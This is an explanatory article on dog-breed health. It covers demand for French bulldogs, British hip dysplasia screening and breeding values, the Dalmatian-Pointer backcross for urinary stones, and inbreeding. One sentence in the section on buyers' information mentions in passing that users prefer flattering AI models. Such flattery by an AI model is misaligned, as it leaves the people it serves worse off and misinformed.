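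The two studies probably disagree mostly because they used different images. Bognár and colleagues never showed an extremely short muzzle, because larger changes to the mongrels looked unnatural. Youens and colleagues showed only breeds that are already flat-faced. In the mongrel study, people most often chose the slightly shorter muzzle (37.7% of choices), ahead of the much shorter one (29.0%). If people like a face somewhat shorter than an ordinary mongrel's but longer than a typical French bulldog's, both results could be right. Neither team tested the whole range, so this remains a guess. Youens and colleagues also changed the skin folds and tail, so their respondents may have been reacting to the wrinkles as much as to the muzzle.

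The question order probably widened the gap. For consistency, Youens and colleagues always showed the less extreme dog first, then the typical dog, then the most extreme one. Respondents who lost enthusiasm or judged the later dogs against the first would have given falling scores. Each breed's questions about health and ethics also came before the question about ownership. Respondents had already been thinking about the subject, because the survey asked them to write down the advantages and disadvantages of crossing a short-muzzled breed with a longer-muzzled one before it showed them the images, according to another paper from the same survey, *You could get the best of both breeds* (Youens, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026).

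Bognár and colleagues tried to hide their interest in flat-faced dogs by inferring respondents' attitudes from general questions about which breeds they liked or disliked, and by mixing up the order of the photographs. They also quizzed respondents on the health problems of three breeds, but do not specify in their methods whether the quiz came before or after the photographs.

Recruitment is a weaker explanation for the contradiction. Youens and colleagues recruited through dog groups on social media, vets' practices and animal charities, and by emailing 962 owners of pugs and pug crosses who were taking part in related research. The one in five respondents who worked with animals gave lower scores. Bognár and colleagues advertised on the Facebook pages of a Hungarian dog-behaviour research group, but reached so few fans of flat-faced dogs that they also posted in groups for those breeds.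 Even so, people who disliked flat-faced dogs outnumbered those who liked them, 38% to 29%, which should have made a preference for short muzzles harder to find. About nine in ten respondents to each survey were women, so neither survey represents the general public well.

People who like moderate dogs may also choose more extreme ones when they want a recognisable breed. When Youens and colleagues asked which of the English bulldog images showed a purebred dog, 70.1% picked the most extreme version and 28.7% the least extreme. Many people apparently see the exaggeration as part of what defines the breed. The average wish to own the less extreme French bulldog was also low, at 3.38 out of 10, partly because most respondents had chosen other kinds of dog.

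### Faces like babies and friends like family

A widely cited explanation for the appeal of short muzzles is the "baby schema", a set of infant features that includes a flat face, a large forehead and big eyes. Flat-faced dogs have all three, and these features attract attention and make people want to care for whoever has them. In the mongrel study, among people with no prior opinion of flat-faced breeds, those who thought of the ideal dog as being like a child had about 1.7 times the odds of choosing a shorter muzzle.

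The evidence that people prefer shorter muzzles because they want to nurture is mixed. Bognár and colleagues found no link between this preference and enjoying the care of a dog. They suggest that any such motive may be unconscious, but they could not test that with their data. Older respondents liked shorter muzzles more than younger ones did, the opposite of what the team had expected from research on the baby schema.

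The Danish survey summarises earlier British research on 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and English bulldogs. In that research, appearance first attracted owners, but the dogs' behaviour and the bond with them did much to keep owners loyal. Of these owners, 93% said they were highly likely to get the same breed again. In the Danish survey itself, 81% of the French bulldog owners who planned to get another dog said they would probably or very probably choose another French bulldog.

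In an earlier Danish study, owners of Chihuahuas and Cavalier King Charles spaniels were more attached to dogs with more health and behaviour problems, perhaps because looking after a sick dog brings the owner closer to it. French bulldog owners in that study, however, were less inclined to buy the breed again the more problems their dog had. Surveys may also exaggerate owners' loyalty to the breed. The 2025 survey found most of its respondents in French bulldog groups on Facebook, and people whose dog died young or who gave the breed up in despair are less likely to belong to those groups.

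### How symptoms become normal

Some owners treat signs of disease as ordinary features of the breed, which vets call normalisation. Narrow airways are so common in French bulldogs that a dog that snores and tires quickly may seem typical. Some owners praise such breeds for their "lazy" temperament, though Youens and colleagues point out that the dogs probably avoid exercise because they cannot breathe well enough. Åsbjer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 58% of owners whose dogs had obstructed breathing said their dog had no breathing problem.

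The Danish survey shows that owners can notice signs of illness and still treat them as normal. Almost three quarters reported that their dog snored, and nearly half that it coped badly with heat. About 30% said their dog had breathing problems, but only 60% of those owners had taken the dog to a vet for them, compared with over 90% of owners whose dogs had allergies or spinal disease. Owners evidently considered breathing problems less urgent. Cost may also put people off, since surgery is the main treatment for the obstruction.

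Owners can also accept that the breed has health problems but see their own dog as an exception. In the same survey, 56% thought French bulldogs were less healthy than other breeds, but 64% thought their own dog was healthier than other French bulldogs. If the sample resembles the breed as a whole, many of the 64% must be wrong, because at most half of the dogs can be healthier than the median. Half of the dogs were between one and three years old, so some owners may not have seen their dog's worst health problems yet.

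Vets could correct these beliefs, but few people consult one before buying a dog. According to British research that the Danish survey cites, vets also worry that frank advice about flat-faced breeds will damage their relationship with existing clients.

### Fashion and films

Affection explains why owners come back to the breed, but not why so many people wanted a French bulldog in 2021 and so few registered one by 2025. Buyers copy one another. *Fashion vs function in cultural evolution* (Ghirlanda, Acerbi, Herzog and Serpell, 2013) compared the popularity of dog breeds between 1926 and 2005 with their health, longevity and behaviour. Popularity generally didn't correlate with any of these qualities, except that popular breeds tended to have more inherited disorders. That may partly reflect how closely vets study common breeds, but it doesn't support the idea that buyers favour healthy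 breeds.

A year later, in *Dog Movie Stars and Dog Breed Popularity*, Ghirlanda, Acerbi and Herzog found that films featuring dogs were often followed by a rise in the featured breed's popularity, in some cases for up to ten years. The effect was larger for films with more viewers on their opening weekend, which is consistent with the films causing the rise. It was strongest in the early twentieth century and has weakened since, so the French bulldog boom shouldn't be attributed to any particular film. Celebrities, advertising and social media may now also influence which breeds become popular, though neither paper measured their effect on French bulldogs.

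Fashion would also explain why breeds come and go. The Saint Bernard was the seventh most common breed in the American registry fifty years ago and ranked 63rd last year, according to AP. If the French bulldog is following the same path, health campaigns may have contributed less to the fall in registrations than campaigners hope. But British registrations of English bulldogs and pugs also fell between 2024 and 2025, by 30% and 37%, which suggests that buyers may be turning against flat faces in general. Less encouragingly, dachshunds have risen into the top five in America, and their long backs and short legs raise their risk of spinal disease.

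### How much of the demand is the owners' own, and is it informed?

Owners are responsible for most of the demand for French bulldogs. No judge made them buy one, and breeders outside the registry would not keep producing the dogs without buyers. Youens and colleagues cite a Kennel Club estimate that only 2% of dogs have ever entered a show, so judges can have done little to drive the boom.

It is less clear that owners want the most harmful shapes. Moderate French bulldogs are uncommon, so buyers mostly have to choose among very flat-faced dogs, and their purchases do not show that they prefer these to dogs with longer muzzles. The image ratings suggest that many would accept a longer muzzle, but not whether they would seek out such a dog, pay more for it or join a breeder's waiting list. Youens and colleagues also warn that what people say in a survey may not match what they do.

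Buyers are also better informed about the breed than about the dog they will take home. In the Swedish survey, 98% of owners had heard at least a little about health problems in short-nosed dogs. In the mongrel study, knowing of more health problems made no difference to which muzzle enthusiasts of flat-faced breeds preferred, but it did among people who were neutral or hostile to such breeds. More information about a breed's health will therefore not change much for some buyers, who know the risk but either give it little weight or expect their own dog to escape it. Their preference can be sincere and still leave them worse off, as can users' preference for flattering AI models.

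Information about particular dogs may have more effect. Of the Danish owners who wanted another French bulldog, 79% said they would probably or very probably prefer a puppy whose parents had undergone respiratory functional grading, the breathing test before and after exercise. They were less keen to have their own dogs graded. The test had only recently become available in Denmark, and 83% of the owners had not had their current dog graded. Nearly half of those said they were unlikely to.

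## Hip dysplasia and sixty years of screening

Breeders in Britain have graded dogs' hips since 1965, much as they can now grade breathing, and geneticists have used the scores to measure how fast each breed improved. Breed standards did much less to cause hip dysplasia than to cause obstructed airways, which makes the two conditions useful to compare.

### A loose joint with many causes

In a dog with hip dysplasia, the hip joint grows loose, so the ball at the top of the thigh bone moves about in its socket. Over the years this movement wears the joint surfaces and leads to osteoarthritis, which vets cannot reverse. Affected dogs may limp, groan when they lie down or avoid stairs. *Leaps and bounds* (2025), the British Veterinary Association's (BVA) history of hip screening, puts the cost of surgery at £6,000 to £10,000 per hip, and most affected dogs have dysplasia in both hips.

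Many genes contribute to hip dysplasia, most of them slightly. Researchers have located several, but *Effectiveness of Canine Hip Dysplasia and Elbow Dysplasia Improvement Programs* (James, McDonnell and Lewis, 2020) notes that it is not always clear how much of the inherited risk these explain. In the 1990s breeders expected a DNA test that never arrived, and fewer of them had their dogs X-rayed while they waited.

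Obesity and too much exercise during growth also raise the risk of hip dysplasia. Lewis, Blott and Woolliams (2010), in *Genetic Evaluation of Hip Score in UK Labrador Retrievers*, analysed the scores of 25,243 Labradors and found that dogs born in winter scored one or two points worse than dogs born in summer. They also found that the same genes affected a dog's left and right hips, but the non-genetic influences on the two sides had a correlation of only 0.57, so a dog's two hips can differ for reasons other than its genes.

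### How far breed standards are to blame

Few breed standards ask for anything that directly produces a loose hip. The most likely indirect route is size. *Inherited defects in pedigree dogs* (Asher, Diesel and colleagues, 2009) links hip dysplasia to body shape because large breeds are heavy and grow fast. But size is not the whole explanation. In BVA's *Hip Dysplasia Scheme Breed Specific Statistics 2025*, where a lower score means better hips, the median over the previous five years was 9 for Great Danes and 25 for the much smaller Sussex spaniel.

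Crossbreeds get hip dysplasia too. The 308 scored in those five years had a median of 10, compared with 8 for Labradors, and one scored 102 out of 106. Owners volunteered these dogs, so the scores cannot be used to estimate how common the disease is in either population, but there is no evidence in them that crossbreeding alone protects a dog.

Critics of the German shepherd's show lines suspect that the breed's sloping back, and the crouched hind legs that go with it, harm the hips. Hip scores give this little support. The breed's median score over the same five years was 11, equal to that of the golden retriever, which has a level back. The German shepherd's inherited risk of bad hips also fell between 1990 and 2011. If the breed's backs were getting steeper over that period, any harm from the slope was too small to prevent the improvement.

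These results do not rule out harm from the sloping back. The British screening studies did not record the slope of the dogs' backs, and vets X-ray each dog while it is unconscious or heavily sedated, so the score does not measure how it stands or walks. A steep slope could impair a dog's movement without changing its hip score. A proper test would compare sloping and level-backed German shepherds of similar weight and upbringing.

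### The X-ray and the score

BVA and the Kennel Club launched their hip scheme in 1965, giving each dog a pass, a "breeder's letter" or a fail. Very few dogs passed, so breeders had little to help them choose among the rest. Malcolm Willis, a geneticist who bred German shepherds, persuaded the scheme to adopt its own graded score in 1983. Sweden was already grading that breed's hips.

That score is still in use. BVA's *British Veterinary Association/Royal Kennel Club Hip Dysplasia Scheme* (2026) sets out the procedure. A vet anaesthetises or deeply sedates a dog at least one year old, lays it on its back with its hind legs extended, and X-rays the pelvis. Two specialists then agree a score for each of nine features of each hip, including looseness, bone shape and signs of arthritis. Eight features score from 0 to 6 and one from 0 to 5, so the maximum is 53 for each hip and 106 for the dog.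 A total of 30 can mean severe dysplasia, and a dog with 50 or more may have difficulty walking.

The BVA advises breeders who want to reduce the risk to use only dogs that score below their breed's median. A golden retriever would need 10 or less. The advice rules out many dogs that seem sound, since a dog with a high score may not go lame for years, if ever. The Kennel Club publishes registered dogs' scores, so a puppy buyer can look up the parents.

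### What the scores show

A falling average score could come from better feeding as well as better genes. To separate the two, geneticists use a dog's own scores and those of its relatives to calculate its estimated breeding value (EBV), a prediction of the genetic risk it passes on. *Comparative analyses of genetic trends and prospects for selection* (Lewis, Blott and Woolliams, 2013) calculated EBVs for fifteen British breeds, using 142,287 hip scores. Heritability averaged 0.38, high enough for breeders to make steady progress.

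Genetic change is measured in standard deviations of inherited risk within the breed, and a minus sign means improvement. The fourth column is the share of dogs, starting with the worst, that breeders would have had to leave out of breeding to produce that change. The last column comes from BVA's 2025 statistics.

| Breed | Heritability | Genetic change, 1990–2011 | Worst dogs left out, in effect | Median score, 2021–2025 |
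|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland | 0.46 | −0.82 | under 12% | 10 |
| Gordon setter | 0.43 | −0.82 | under 18% | 10 |
| Labrador | 0.33 | −0.77 | under 16% | 8 |
| Golden retriever | 0.40 | −0.71 | under 13% | 11 |
| German shepherd | 0.35 | −0.48 | under 8% | 11 |
| Flat-coated retriever | 0.28 | −0.17 | under 2% | 7 |
| Bearded collie | 0.46 | −0.12 | under 2% | 9 |
| Siberian husky | 0.48 | +0.25 | none | 6 |

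Fourteen of the fifteen breeds improved, at rates from 0.13% a year in flat-coated retrievers to almost 2% in Newfoundlands. The husky got worse by 0.8% a year, though it still had the best hips of the fifteen. Lewis and colleagues suspect that sled work once weeded out lame dogs without hip scoring, and that this selection weakened as the husky became a popular pet and show dog. British husky registrations rose from 829 in 2000 to 2,209 in 2010.

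James and colleagues followed six large breeds for longer. The average hip score fell in all six among dogs born between 1990 and 2014, and the worst scores fell furthest, so fewer dogs now have severely malformed hips. The Labrador's average estimated breeding value improved every year from 1990 to 2018, but the Newfoundland's was no better in 2017 than in 2007. All three authors work for the Kennel Club, which helps run the screening scheme.

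Genes account for much of the improvement, but not all. The average Labrador's score fell by 20% between dogs born in 1996 and those born in 2006, and Lewis and colleagues attribute a fall of about 13% to genetic change. The scores may also make the breeds' hips look better than they are, because owners do not have to submit an X-ray that looks bad. BVA urges owners to submit every one, "whatever the state of the hips". If owners became more likely to withhold bad X-rays over the years, some of the apparent improvement is not real.

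Other countries also made uneven progress. British Labradors improved by 0.43 genetic standard deviations in the decade to 2006. The Labrador study compares this with 0.67 for Swedish Rottweilers between 1992 and 2002, and 0.37 for American Labradors over the 35 years to 2005. The scoring systems and breeds differ, so the comparison is rough. In Finland, the disease became rarer in some breeds and more common in others, even with a hip score limit for registration. *Long-term genetic selection reduced prevalence of hip and elbow dysplasia* (Oberbauer, Keller and Famula, 2017) reports overall improvement across 60 breeds, based on more than a million American hip records. *Monitoring Hip and Elbow Dysplasia Achieved Modest Genetic Improvement* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2013) describes the improvement in 74 American breeds over 40 years as modest.

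### Why progress was slow

Testing is voluntary, and many breeders skip it. For puppies born between 2016 and 2018, the share of parents with a hip score ranged from 44% for German shepherd sires to 73% for golden retriever dams. These shares rose during the 1990s and then levelled off.

More testing alone would not have been enough. Across the fifteen breeds, Lewis and colleagues found no significant link between the share of parents tested and genetic progress. James and colleagues suggest that some breeders may test because their peers expect it and then disregard the result, although the researchers could not observe how breeders decide. Labrador breeders seem to have made partial use of the results. Between 1990 and 2018 the mean score of tested parents fell but the median hardly moved, which suggests that breeders stopped using the worst dogs without seeking out the best.

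For many years, BVA recommended breeding from dogs that scored below the breed mean (lower scores are better). A few very bad scores raise the mean, and in Labradors the published mean of 15 was worse than the scores of about four dogs in five. A breeder could therefore follow the advice and exclude only the worst 18% or 19%. Lewis and colleagues applied the breeder's equation to the observed progress and estimated that Labrador breeders had in effect excluded the worst 15%. Breeders had come close to following the guideline, but the guideline was weak. Breeding from the better half would have brought more than 2.5 times the progress.

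Breeders must also weigh hips against other aims. The BVA mentions aggression and severe hereditary diseases, and breeders who show their dogs want a winning head and coat too. A breeder who wants dogs from the better half of the breed on each of three unrelated traits can use only one in eight. A show judge cannot see a hip joint, so a dog with poor hips can still win and attract stud bookings. No study has measured how much show ambitions slow hip improvement, but they need not prevent it. Gordon setter breeders, who register only about 324 dogs a year, tested over 80% of parents and selected harder against bad hips than breeders of any other breed in the table.

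### How estimated breeding values improve on raw scores

A hip score measures a dog's joints, which are only a partial guide to the genes a breeder wants to know about. If two Labradors each score four points below the breed average, where lower scores are better, and heritability is 0.35, each dog's expected breeding value from its own score alone is 0.35 × −4 = −1.4 points.

Now suppose that the first dog's parents have EBVs averaging −2 and the second dog's parents average +2. The parents already account for some of each dog's genetic value, so its own score now gets a weight of about 0.27 instead of 0.35:

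First dog: −2 + 0.27 × (−4 − (−2)) = −2.5

Second dog: +2 + 0.27 × (−4 − 2) = +0.4

The second dog has good hips but will probably pass on slightly worse genes than average. The weight of 0.27 comes from the Labrador study's figures. An EBV based on relatives alone has an accuracy of 0.55 there, meaning that the estimate has a correlation of 0.55 with the dog's true genetic value. As a share of the total variance in scores, the genetic variance left unexplained is 0.35 × (1 − 0.55²) = 0.24, and the non-genetic variance is 0.65. The weight is the unexplained genetic variance divided by the sum of the two, 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.65) = 0.27. A full calculation uses the logarithm of the score, adds siblings and offspring, and corrects for factors such as age and sex. The Kennel Club repeats it about four times a year, according to its *Estimated breeding values*.

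In the Labrador study, selecting on a dog's own score had an accuracy of 0.59, compared with 0.70 for selecting on its EBV. Progress is proportional to accuracy, so breeders using EBVs would improve hips 19% faster with no other change. The advantage is larger for puppies, which are too young to X-ray. Their parents' average score predicts their genetic value with an accuracy of 0.42 at best, compared with 0.55 for the EBV. Every registered dog in a breed with EBVs gets one, including dogs that nobody has tested.

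But better information does little if breeders remain unselective. At the rate Lewis and colleagues observed, halving the Labrador's median score from 10 to 5 would take over 44 years using raw scores and just over 37 using EBVs. The study of fifteen breeds projects that choosing only parents with better-than-average EBVs would lower the median by five points in 9 years for Newfoundlands, compared with 30 under the old guidelines, and in 18 years for bearded collies, compared with more than 300.

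Choosing parents by EBV can raise inbreeding, as selection on any trait can, because close relatives tend to have similar values. EBVs also become less accurate if owners stop having their dogs X-rayed.

The hip score is itself a proxy for a life without pain. Vets can also measure how far the ball of the joint pulls away from its socket, known as the distraction index. James and colleagues cite a study in which this index revealed a continuing risk of arthritis in dogs whose ordinary hip X-rays were graded "excellent". Leighton, Holle and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic improvement of hip-extended scores in 3 breeds of guide dogs*, analysed dogs from The Seeing Eye, an American guide-dog organisation that selects its breeding stock using EBVs. In its German shepherds, the strength of the genetic correlation between the two measures was only 0.28, so breeding for one would do little to improve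 the other. The paper's title describes "notable progress" but says "more improvement is needed", even with the organisation's own breeding programme.

### Most inherited disorders have no known link to shape

Asher and colleagues searched the literature on Britain's 50 most popular dog breeds to count how many inherited disorders come from the look that breeders select for. They found 396 disorders. Body shape or coat directly caused 63 of these and made another 21 worse, together 21% of the total. The other 312 had no reported link to appearance.

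Some of those links connect a disorder directly to a trait named in the standard. The ridge of hair that defines the Rhodesian ridgeback is genetically tied to dermoid sinus, a skin defect found in 5% to 6% of the breed. Avoiding matings between two ridged dogs might almost eliminate the defect. The pug's standard at the time described a double curl in the tail as "highly desirable", although curly tails are associated with malformed vertebrae. All 50 breeds had at least one such link. The German shepherd had the most disorders overall, with 77, but 58 of them had no reported link to its shape.

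The share of disorders doesn't measure how much dogs suffer, because the count gives a rare skin complaint the same weight as obstructed breathing. The team found prevalence figures for only 36 of the 84 disorders linked to appearance, ten of them from Britain. They also counted a breed as prone to a disorder if any source suggested it, even if another disagreed, so breeds that vets have studied heavily probably look worse than they are.

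Rewriting breed standards would do little about the other 312. The review *The challenges of pedigree dog health* attributes disorders of this kind to inbreeding, popular sires and the small number of dogs that founded each breed. Most of those with a known mode of inheritance appear only in dogs with two faulty copies of a gene.

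## Dalmatians, uric acid and the closed registry

When a disorder appears only in dogs with two faulty copies of a gene, breeders can usually avoid it by not mating two carriers. Dalmatian breeders could not do this with urinary stones, because every Dalmatian already had two copies of the variant responsible for them. In 1973 a geneticist crossed a Dalmatian with a Pointer to bring back the normal gene. The American Kennel Club (AKC) briefly accepted the descendants in 1981 but did not accept them permanently until 2011.

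### A fault that probably came with the spots

Animals produce uric acid when they break down purines, compounds found in food and in their own cells. Most mammals turn the uric acid into allantoin, which dissolves easily, but Dalmatians, like people, excrete much of it unchanged. Bannasch, Safra and colleagues traced this trait in Dalmatians to SLC2A9, a gene for a protein that carries uric acid into and out of cells (*Mutations in the SLC2A9 Gene Cause Hyperuricosuria and Hyperuricemia in the Dog*, 2008). Dalmatians have a working enzyme for making allantoin, but their liver cells cannot take in the uric acid it acts on. Their kidneys also fail to reclaim uric acid from the urine, where it can form crystals and stones.

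All 247 Dalmatians the team tested had two copies of the variant, and none of the 378 dogs from 58 other breeds had any. The team did find it in bulldogs and Black Russian terriers that had formed stones.

The AKC Canine Health & Welfare Advisory Committee (2010) cited published rates of stones in male Dalmatians of 13.8% to 34.3%. Females develop them much less often. A stone can block the urethra, the tube that drains the bladder, and a complete blockage can kill the dog.

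Bannasch and colleagues think the variant probably spread through the whole breed because breeders selected for more distinctive spots. SLC2A9 appears to lie close to a gene that modifies spot size, and neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together. Breeders who chose the dogs with the best spots would then have unknowingly chosen the faulty copy too, a correlated response that left no normal copies in the breed. The evidence is indirect, but the explanation fits the early descendants of the Pointer cross, whose spots were smaller and less defined than usual, according to Whole Dog Journal.

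### Why selection within the breed could not remove it

Selection works only on inherited differences, and every Dalmatian has the same fault. Even if a breeder mated the two Dalmatians with the lowest uric acid in the world, every puppy would inherit two faulty copies of the gene. The AKC's committee pointed out that breeders of bulldogs and Black Russian terriers have an easier task, because many of their dogs still have the normal gene and a DNA test can identify those dogs.

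Dalmatian breeders might still have selected against the stones themselves, if other genes affect which dogs form them. In 2010 the Dalmatian Club of America was funding a study of brothers to find out why some males form stones and others do not. If this selection had worked, fewer dogs would have become sick, but the breed's uric acid would have stayed high.

### The Pointer cross and its arithmetic

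Robert Schaible taught at Indiana University's medical school and also bred, showed and judged Dalmatians. He mated a champion Pointer to a Dalmatian bitch, and all the puppies received one normal copy of the gene from their father, which is enough to keep uric acid low. Schaible bred one of the puppies to a Dalmatian and kept breeding its descendants to Dalmatians, a procedure called backcrossing. On average, half the puppies in each backcross litter inherit the normal copy, and a urine test identifies them. Among 28 later backcross dogs that Bannasch and colleagues tested, the ratio of uric acid to creatinine, another waste product in urine, ranged from 0.23 to 0.47 in the dogs with low uric acid and from 1.2 to 4.0 in those with high uric acid.

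The first litter was half Pointer, and each backcross halves the expected share again. After n backcrosses it is:

Pointer share = 1/2^(n+1)

This gives 1/64, or 1.6%, after five backcrosses and 1/2,048, or about 0.05%, after ten. The AKC's committee used the same reasoning to describe the dogs of 2010, at least twelve generations on, as more than 99.97% Dalmatian.

The formula gives the average for genes that nobody selects. Dogs inherit DNA in long stretches, so by keeping the normal copy of SLC2A9 in every generation, Schaible also kept the Pointer DNA on either side of it. By a standard approximation, about 20 million of the 2.4 billion DNA letters in one set of chromosomes would still come from the Pointer after ten backcrosses. That is roughly 0.4% of the dog's DNA, counting both sets, or eight or nine times what the formula predicts. The true stretch may well be shorter, because breeders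 who preferred larger spots would have favoured puppies that had lost the Pointer's version of the neighbouring spot gene.

### Thirty years outside the American registry

Schaible applied for AKC registration in 1980, after seven years and five generations of backcrossing. The AKC consulted the board of the Dalmatian Club of America and registered two dogs in 1981. AKC president William Stifel wrote that where science could correct such a problem and preserve the breed standard, it was "incumbent upon the American Kennel Club to lead the way". Breeders objected, and the AKC soon stopped registering more of the dogs (Powell, 2011, *The Dalmatian/Pointer Backcross Project*). The Dalmatian Club's members voted against registration in 1984.

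The AKC could not stop anyone breeding the backcross dogs, and a rival registry, the United Kennel Club, accepted them. But most serious breeders wanted AKC papers for their puppies. Kinship's *DNA Test Helps Dalmatians* reports that few breeders were using the backcross dogs by 2005, when Schaible was limited to the number he could keep himself. The AKC's decision had almost eliminated the normal gene from Dalmatians a second time.

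Genetic research revived the project. The backcross family was the only group of near-Dalmatians in which some dogs had the normal gene and others did not, and Bannasch's team used it to locate the gene, SLC2A9. The AKC's health charity and the Dalmatian Club of America helped pay for the work, which led to a DNA test that made the dogs much easier to use for breeding. A dog with two normal copies of the gene passes one to every puppy, so none of its puppies has high uric acid. Urine tests cannot distinguish such a dog from one with a single normal copy, so before the DNA test breeders had to raise several puppies and breed from them to find out. Powell, who supported the project, calls the discovery the catalyst for the club's change of mind.

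The change was slow. The Dalmatian Club of America's *Board of Governors Meeting Minutes* (2008) record that members voted 324 to 279 that year against even discussing registration. The club's president attributed this partly to questions about the dogs that researchers had not yet answered to everyone's satisfaction. By the following February, three board members had resigned and Powell had left the club, according to the *Board of Governors Meeting Minutes* (2009).

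*It's All About the Spots* (Bernardi, 2010), an editorial in a dog-show magazine, listed the opponents' reasons. They said that stones were not a significant problem, that owners could manage them with diet and plenty of water, that the dogs were poorly spotted and not really purebred, and that their supporters were helping the animal rights movement discredit pedigree dogs. The first reason is hard to defend, because in a study the club itself had funded, 33% of males and 5% of females had stones that needed treatment during their lives. Diet helps, but the owner has to keep to it for the dog's whole life. The complaint about spots was fair for the early generations, and breeders could answer it only by breeding dogs with better spots.

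The AKC's committee strongly recommended accepting the dogs under a controlled programme. In August 2010 a motion to refuse them failed when the AKC's board split five to five, with three abstentions. Two of the five who voted to refuse were Dalmatian breeders. The board then asked the breed club to poll its members again, and in June 2011 they voted 305 to 253 to accept the dogs, according to *We are Dal-lighted!* (2011), a post on the campaigning blog Pedigree Dogs Exposed. The yes vote had risen by only 26 since 2008, while the no vote had fallen by 71. The totals do not show whether opponents had changed their minds, left the club or not voted.

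The AKC's board unanimously approved registration in July and added a letter to the dogs' registration numbers so that breeders could knowingly choose or avoid them. At the same meeting, according to the board's minutes (American Kennel Club, 2011), it also opened the Lhasa Apso's stud book to a limited number of dogs from Tibetan stock at that breed club's request. The AKC was evidently willing to admit outside dogs when the breed club wanted them. Bernardi notes that it had also admitted racing greyhounds and large numbers of coonhounds against the breed clubs' wishes, and she suspects that the extra registrations influenced those decisions. The backcross Dalmatians would have added only 50 or 60 dogs.

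Puppy buyers had no vote, but the people who did had more at stake than a show judge does. Most of them presumably kept Dalmatians, and some must have nursed dogs with stones. Yet for nearly three decades they preferred to keep out the only remedy for the cause of the stones.

### Britain accepts the dogs and Croatia rejects them

The British Kennel Club had registered two of the dogs by mid-2010, over the breed clubs' objections. Its general policy was to consider outcrosses that might benefit health, but it required two championship judges to confirm that an imported dog looked like a Dalmatian (MRCVSonline's *Low Uric Acid Dalmatian Imported From the USA*). In 2011, when a backcross bitch called Fiona appeared at Crufts, Britain's largest dog show, two British Dalmatian clubs condemned the decision, according to The Field. The breed clubs have since backed a scheme for recording SLC2A9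 test results, which the Kennel Club announced in *New Health Programme For Dalmatians*.

By contrast, the Croatian Kennel Club stopped registering backcross dogs, according to Pedigree Dogs Exposed (2018), which is strongly partisan and reported that Bulgaria had recently done the same. The Croatian Kennel Club is responsible for the breed standard because the FCI recognises Croatia as the Dalmatian's country of origin. Croatia's Dalmatian club said there was no place for "mix breed" dogs. Krunoslav Brčić-Kostić, a Croatian biologist, argued on scientific grounds that the dogs probably still had Pointer genes close to SLC2A9, including some that affect spots, and that the Pointer might have brought in harmful recessive variants, which are hard to eliminate.

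He was probably right about the neighbouring genes, given the arithmetic of backcrossing. But judges can see a dog's spots for themselves, and the blog reports that backcross dogs were winning at shows and that a leading Croatian breeder and judge had recently praised one. His second worry is weaker. If a puppy in the first litter inherited a faulty gene copy from the Pointer elsewhere in its DNA, a particular descendant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still carrying it after ten backcrosses. A recessive variant this rare does harm only if two carriers mate. The blog also reports that no new disease had appeared in 45 years, though it cites no systematic health survey.

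### Inbreeding and popular sires

The Pointer cross repaired one gene but did very little to reduce inbreeding. Geneticists measure inbreeding by F, the probability that a dog's two copies of a gene are identical because both came from one ancestor. Puppies of unrelated parents have an F of 0, those of first cousins 0.0625 and those of full siblings 0.25. In *The effect of inbreeding, body size and morphology on health*, Bannasch, Famula and colleagues (2021) estimated F from the DNA of 49,378 dogs in 227 breeds. The average was 0.249, and only twelve breeds were below 0.10. The Royal Kennel Club has refused since 2009 to register litters from first-degree relatives, as *You could get the best of both breeds or the worst* notes, but the average breed is already about as inbred as the puppies of full siblings.

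How fast inbreeding builds up in a closed registry depends on how many dogs breed. With M breeding males and N breeding females, all used equally and mated at random, F rises in each generation by about:

ΔF = 1/(8M) + 1/(8N)

In a breed with 50 males and 50 females, F rises by 0.5% per generation. If only five of the males breed, F rises by 2.75%. Starting from unrelated dogs, the breed would then reach the current average in about 10 generations instead of 57.

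A popular sire also makes a rare genetic fault common. If he has one faulty copy of a recessive gene, about half his puppies inherit it, though he and they may be healthy. If two of his puppies by different mothers mate, there is a one in four chance that both carry the fault. If both do, about a quarter of their puppies will be ill, so each puppy from such a mating has an overall risk of 1 in 16 for a disease that might otherwise hardly ever appear.

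To see whether inbred breeds are less healthy, Bannasch and colleagues compared their inbreeding estimates with records from a mainly Swedish pet insurer. They counted vet visits for anything other than routine care.

| Inbreeding (F) | Breeds | Vet visits per 10,000 dog-years | Compared with mixed breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.125 | 11 | 1,282 | +1% |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 66 | 1,537 | +22% |
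| Over 0.25 | 85 | 1,626 | +29% |

Part of this gap comes from size and shape, since flat-faced breeds are both more inbred and less healthy. When the team left those breeds out and allowed for body weight, the predicted effect was smaller. A 30 kg dog with an F of 0.40 would need about 10% more vet visits than one with no inbreeding. At the same level of inbreeding, a 60 kg dog would need 37% more than a 5 kg dog. Border terriers, collies and English setters are highly inbred but need little veterinary care, perhaps because sick dogs in earlier generations left few descendants, which removed harmful variants from the breeds. The study used averages for whole breeds, so it cannot show how much inbreeding harms an individual dog.

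Subramanian and Kumar (2024), in *The Association between the Abundance of Homozygous Deleterious Variants and the Morbidity*, analyzed DNA from 392 dogs of 83 breeds and found that breeds needing more veterinary care had about twice as many harmful genetic variants present in two copies as breeds needing less.

The Dalmatian remedy could have made inbreeding worse, because all the normal copies of the gene descend from one Pointer through a small family of dogs. If every breeder had used the same few males to correct the uric acid problem, the breed would have lost much of its remaining genetic variety. The AKC's committee therefore advised introducing the gene slowly, through dogs with varied pedigrees. To reduce inbreeding, breeders would need to outcross to several unrelated dogs and keep much more of the new DNA than 0.05%.

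### The case for keeping breeds pure

The best argument for purity is predictability. Proschowsky and colleagues, who want kennel clubs to reopen their registries, accept that buyers benefit from knowing roughly how large a dog will grow, how it will behave, how much grooming it will need and which diseases to watch for. But predictability does not require a high F. The least inbred breeds in the 2021 study included the Danish-Swedish farmdog and the mudi, a Hungarian herding dog, and Bannasch and colleagues cite such breeds as evidence that a consistent type is possible without much inbreeding. After ten backcrosses, a Dalmatian with a Pointer ancestor is also about as predictable as any other Dalmatian. The argument is stronger against crossing pugs with longer-muzzled dogs, because the purpose of that cross is to change the look that buyers recognise.

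The Kennel Club also argues that nobody can know whether breeders outside reputable registries test for disease or consider genetic diversity. That is a good reason to record every dog's parents, but not to refuse a dog whose parents are on record. The AKC's committee found that the backcross dogs' DNA tests fully matched their pedigrees and urine tests, and any breeder can trace the line by the letter in the dogs' registration numbers.

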